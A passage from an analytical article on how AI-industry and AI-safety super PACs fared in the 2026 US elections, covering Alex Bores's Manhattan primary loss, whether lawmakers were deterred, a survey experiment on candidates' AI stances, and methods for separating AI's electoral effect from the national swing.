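Bores, a member of New York's State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier models. In 2026 he ran for the Manhattan congressional seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat. Leading the Future had pledged the previous November to stop him, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

Some of the network's ads attacked Bores over an earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration authorities. None asked Manhattan Democrats to oppose AI safety. The network normally campaigned on other issues. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a study of more than 300 online ad campaigns, found one ad praising a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, because he "fought back against MAGA," and another promoting a Texas Republican,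 Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior." Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups' ads in the Illinois primaries in March seldom mentioned either industry. A candidate can therefore lose because of a stance on AI even if voters never judge that stance.

On June 23 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher led 39.1% to 35%. Governor Kathy Hochul, Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported Lasher, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. In all, outside groups spent roughly $18 million in ways that helped Lasher and $15 million in ways that helped Bores. Because these sums were close and Lasher was so well connected, nobody can say that AI money decided the race.

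The attacks may have helped Bores, although he lost. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) reported in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, on the eve of the vote, that he had gained support since the attacks began. They let him run as the candidate the AI industry feared, a message with little appeal in most contests but considerable appeal to Democrats who distrusted the industry. But Piper's evidence cannot separate the effect of the attacks from that of the millions Public First was spending on his behalf, and little-known candidates often gain support anyway.

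Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure. Public First wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, but it spent four-fifths of its Democratic committee's money on one who lost. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), there was neither a simple victory for industry money nor a sign that other candidates would be intimidated.

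Leading the Future also lost some of its own support over the attack. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First's organizers credited the backlash for the $80 million they said they had raised by the end of June. In November the Democratic National Committee presented a rule that would require presidential candidates to denounce certain ads by outside groups, including ads that favor them, to take part in the party's official 2028 debates.

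Fairshake had met little of this resistance in 2024. Few voters think about cryptocurrency, so politicians gained almost nothing by opposing it. Most Americans already had opinions on AI by 2026, and those opinions were mostly unfavorable.

### Did other candidates fall silent?

Bores said after the defeat that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example." It is unclear whether his loss deterred other lawmakers. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the big technology companies, told WIRED that the network had tried to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out," according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Haworth is an opponent describing the network's aim, and she does not name anyone in this account who pulled back.

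Politico's article reported the opposite. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI rules, said that Leading the Future had entered the New York race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians did not seem to fear. Calvin has a motive for saying this, because politicians who believe him will be more willing to support the rules Encode wants.

Politicians' behavior after June supports Calvin's view more than Haworth's. Dozens of members of Congress demanded action on AI in September, less than three months after Bores lost. Wiener won a House seat in November, and so did Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's law on biased algorithms. Some candidates the industry had helped still disagreed with it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he ended up supporting state AI regulations that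 the group's donors oppose. Think Big spent $1.13 million supporting McAdams, who called for federal guardrails after winning and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids."

This evidence comes only from people who spoke. It would miss a state senator who quietly decided not to file a safety bill, and who would be unlikely to admit why. The number of state AI laws fell in the first half of 2026, but President Trump had issued an order against such laws the previous December, so the drop alone doesn't show whether campaign money had an effect.

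A better test would compare state legislators who had sponsored AI bills and then ran for Congress with sponsors who did not run, before and after November 2025, when Leading the Future named Bores as a target. The network posed the greatest threat to those who ran. If they stopped sponsoring AI bills while the others continued, deterrence would be the most likely explanation, though they might also have been too busy campaigning.

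The industry's own network kept a lower profile after New York. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By then, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31% of it in competitive races, and still had $34 million in cash. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises" data center construction.

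Leading the Future gave a different explanation, that money does more in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and shape the candidate's approach to AI. Research on campaigns supports the claim that money does more in primaries. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on general-election choices. Effects were easier to find in primaries, where voters cannot simply follow their party. But Leading the Future's explanation doesn't account for the network's spending on safe candidates in the fall. The iceberg model does, since a legislator who is sure to win will still be voting on AI in January.

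Leading the Future's main committee still had $23.8 million unspent in mid-October and has said it will spend again in 2028, so a member of Congress who plans to write an AI bill next year has to consider that money.

### An experiment with candidates' stances

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans to try to measure how voters would react to a candidate's stance on AI, apart from anything a super PAC does. The survey, reported in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), combined a national sample with larger samples in Michigan and five solidly Republican states: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah.

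Each respondent considered either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their own district and learned one thing about that candidate. The candidate supported one of these:

- laws that make AI companies liable for harm to children
- laws that limit states' power to regulate AI
- faster permits for power generation for AI data centers

Toscano and Stone randomly assigned a candidate's party and stance, then asked respondents whether the information made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The score for each combination of party and stance is the share who said "more likely" minus the share who said "less likely." If 45% said more likely and 20% said less, the score would be +25, even if everyone in the 45% had already intended to vote for that candidate.

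Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, among both Trump and Kamala Harris voters. In the 17 states where Trump won his largest shares of the vote in 2024, voters of both parties reacted strongly against Republican candidates who supported preemption, which limits state AI laws. Republican candidates elsewhere did not face this reaction, and in the most Democratic states Republican voters preferred candidates who supported preemption. Support for faster permits put off Democratic voters and divided Republican voters.

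The pattern makes some sense because, in a Republican state, preemption would override laws that Republicans had written. This would also help explain why Donalds, running in Florida, sided with the states against the donors who had helped him.

The comparison between stances is fair because people were randomly assigned which one to read about. But they reported how they thought they would react, not how they voted, and Toscano and Stone themselves say readers should treat these answers with caution. The survey also gave people one fact about AI, when they would normally be weighing party, prices and immigration, and it included no information about the rival candidate. If both candidates want AI companies to pay when they harm children, neither gains anything from saying so.

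The result on preemption has further weaknesses. Two parties, three stances, three groups of states and two kinds of voter make 36 combinations, with about 170 respondents each on average, although the Republican states had more because of the extra samples. Toscano and Stone grouped the states only after noticing that Republicans in their six chosen states differed from Republicans elsewhere, and grouping states after seeing such a difference can make chance look like a rule. Michigan doesn't fit this grouping, because Republican-leaning voters there were among the most hostile to preemption, yet the experiment found no overall penalty for Republican candidates in the states with middling support for Trump.

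The institute had warned publicly against preemption before the survey. Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions as neutrally as possible, and some respondents complained that the survey favored AI companies. The survey described the stance as support for "laws limiting state AI regulation" and left out the usual argument for it, that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies. In a real campaign, a Republican who supported preemption would make that argument and opponents would answer it, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

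### What the winning percentages measure

After the midterms, both networks claimed success. Public First supported 17 congressional candidates, and ten (59%) won. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races (85%), with two still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, although Leading the Future had the better record.

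Both groups could have had these records without influencing any race. Suppose Leading the Future had chosen 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 40% chance, and had spent nothing. It could have expected 38 wins from the 40 and about three from the eight, for a total of 41. If each of Public First's 17 candidates had a 60% chance, it could have expected about ten wins. These odds are invented, but they show that a winning percentage mostly reflects which races a group enters.

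Leading the Future did enter many safe races. In the Texas primaries in March, its Republican committee spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on another candidate. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that these contests were never close, since both candidates won more than half the vote and so avoided a runoff. The network did worse when it took risks. It spent $1.43 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., more than on any other Democrat, and he lost his Illinois primary. In November its losing candidates included the Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, and Senator Darline Graham, who got 46.5% in heavily Republican South Carolina after AI committees had spent more than $4 million on her.

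Counting dollars instead of candidates does not solve the problem, because a group's result still depends heavily on which party it supports. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates how much of each group's general-election spending went toward the winning side. Among much bigger groups, the figure was 100% of $281.5 million for WinSenate, which supports Democrats, and 3% of $345.1 million for SLF PAC, which supports Republican Senate candidates. SLF PAC's figure was low because its party lost, not because its strategists were incompetent. Party also heavily affects the figure for Defend American Jobs, the crypto industry's Republican committee, which was 22%.

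Public First's best claim to have influenced an election is the primary of Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.62 million supporting her, and she narrowly beat a challenger from the left. The race was close enough that the spending could have decided it even if its effect was small, but nobody knows whether it had any.

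The industry does not need to decide elections to influence policy. Saurav Ghosh of Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that its spending would "absolutely" pay off in the new Congress. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Think Big spent nearly $600,000 to help, said after the election that federal legislation should preserve American innovation and competitiveness, though he may have thought so before. But the network needs few such allies, because 41 senators are enough to stop most bills. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesperson, made much the same point after the results came in.

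### Telling AI apart from the national swing

Most candidates who ran against the AI industry were Democrats, and Democrats gained almost everywhere in 2026. These candidates' victories are consistent with voters punishing support for AI, but also with voters being tired of President Trump and having no view of the candidates' AI policies.

In a few races, both candidates belonged to the same party, so a swing between the parties cannot explain the result. In Los Angeles, Representative Jimmy Gomez lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, a fellow Democrat, after Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of the AI industry, spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 for her. But voters in one of the country's most left-wing districts may simply have wanted a more left-wing member.

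A study of wind power suggests a better method. In 2009 the Liberal government of Ontario, Canada, passed a law that encouraged wind turbines and took away towns' power to block them. Most people in the province liked renewable energy, but many who lived near a planned turbine were furious. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), the political scientist Leah Stokes compared how the Liberal vote changed in precincts with and without wind projects. A province-wide swing against the government would appear in both groups, so a larger loss in precincts with projects would suggest that the projects caused the difference.

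As an invented example, suppose the governor's party falls from 52% to 43% of the vote in precincts within three kilometers of a planned data center, and from 52% to 46% in similar precincts farther away. The 6-point drop farther away has nothing to do with living near the site. Subtracting it from the 9-point drop nearby leaves 3 points that the party lost because of the data center.

This comparison works only if votes in the two kinds of precinct would otherwise have changed in the same way. They might not have, if companies build where people already like the government or where the economy is doing badly. Stokes therefore used wind speed, which influences where developers put turbines but has no other obvious reason to affect how people vote. She estimated that the Liberals lost 4 to 10 percentage points near the projects, with the effect reaching about three kilometers. Voters punished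 the provincial Liberals, who made the policy, but not the federal Liberals.

There seems to be no comparable study yet of how data centers affect incumbents' vote shares. The nearest evidence is the August survey that linked opposition to data centers with plans to vote Democratic, but it could not show which came first. Precinct results from November 2026 would allow a test, particularly in Ohio and Texas, where many sites are close to many voters.

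Researchers studying data centers would have to solve some problems that Stokes did not have. Data centers need high-voltage power lines and fiber-optic cables, but these run near towns and factories, whose voters may differ from their neighbors for other reasons, so researchers can't use either the way Stokes used wind speed. Ontario voters had one government to blame, but in Ohio a county may have rezoned the land, while the legislature passed the tax exemption and a governor of the same party paused it. A study there would need to specify which officials it expects to lose votes. If a data center raises electricity prices across a utility's whole territory, families 50 kilometers away pay more too, and a comparison of near and distant precincts would miss any votes the governor lost throughout the territory because of higher bills.

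The electoral effect of a stance on extinction risk or chatbots is harder still to study because these issues aren't tied to a place. The best available comparison would be between candidates of the same party in districts with similar voting histories, only some of whom campaigned on AI. But candidates choose what to campaign on. A senator with a comfortable lead can risk mentioning human extinction, while one who is two points behind may not be able to, and the warning would then appear to have won votes that the leading senator already had.
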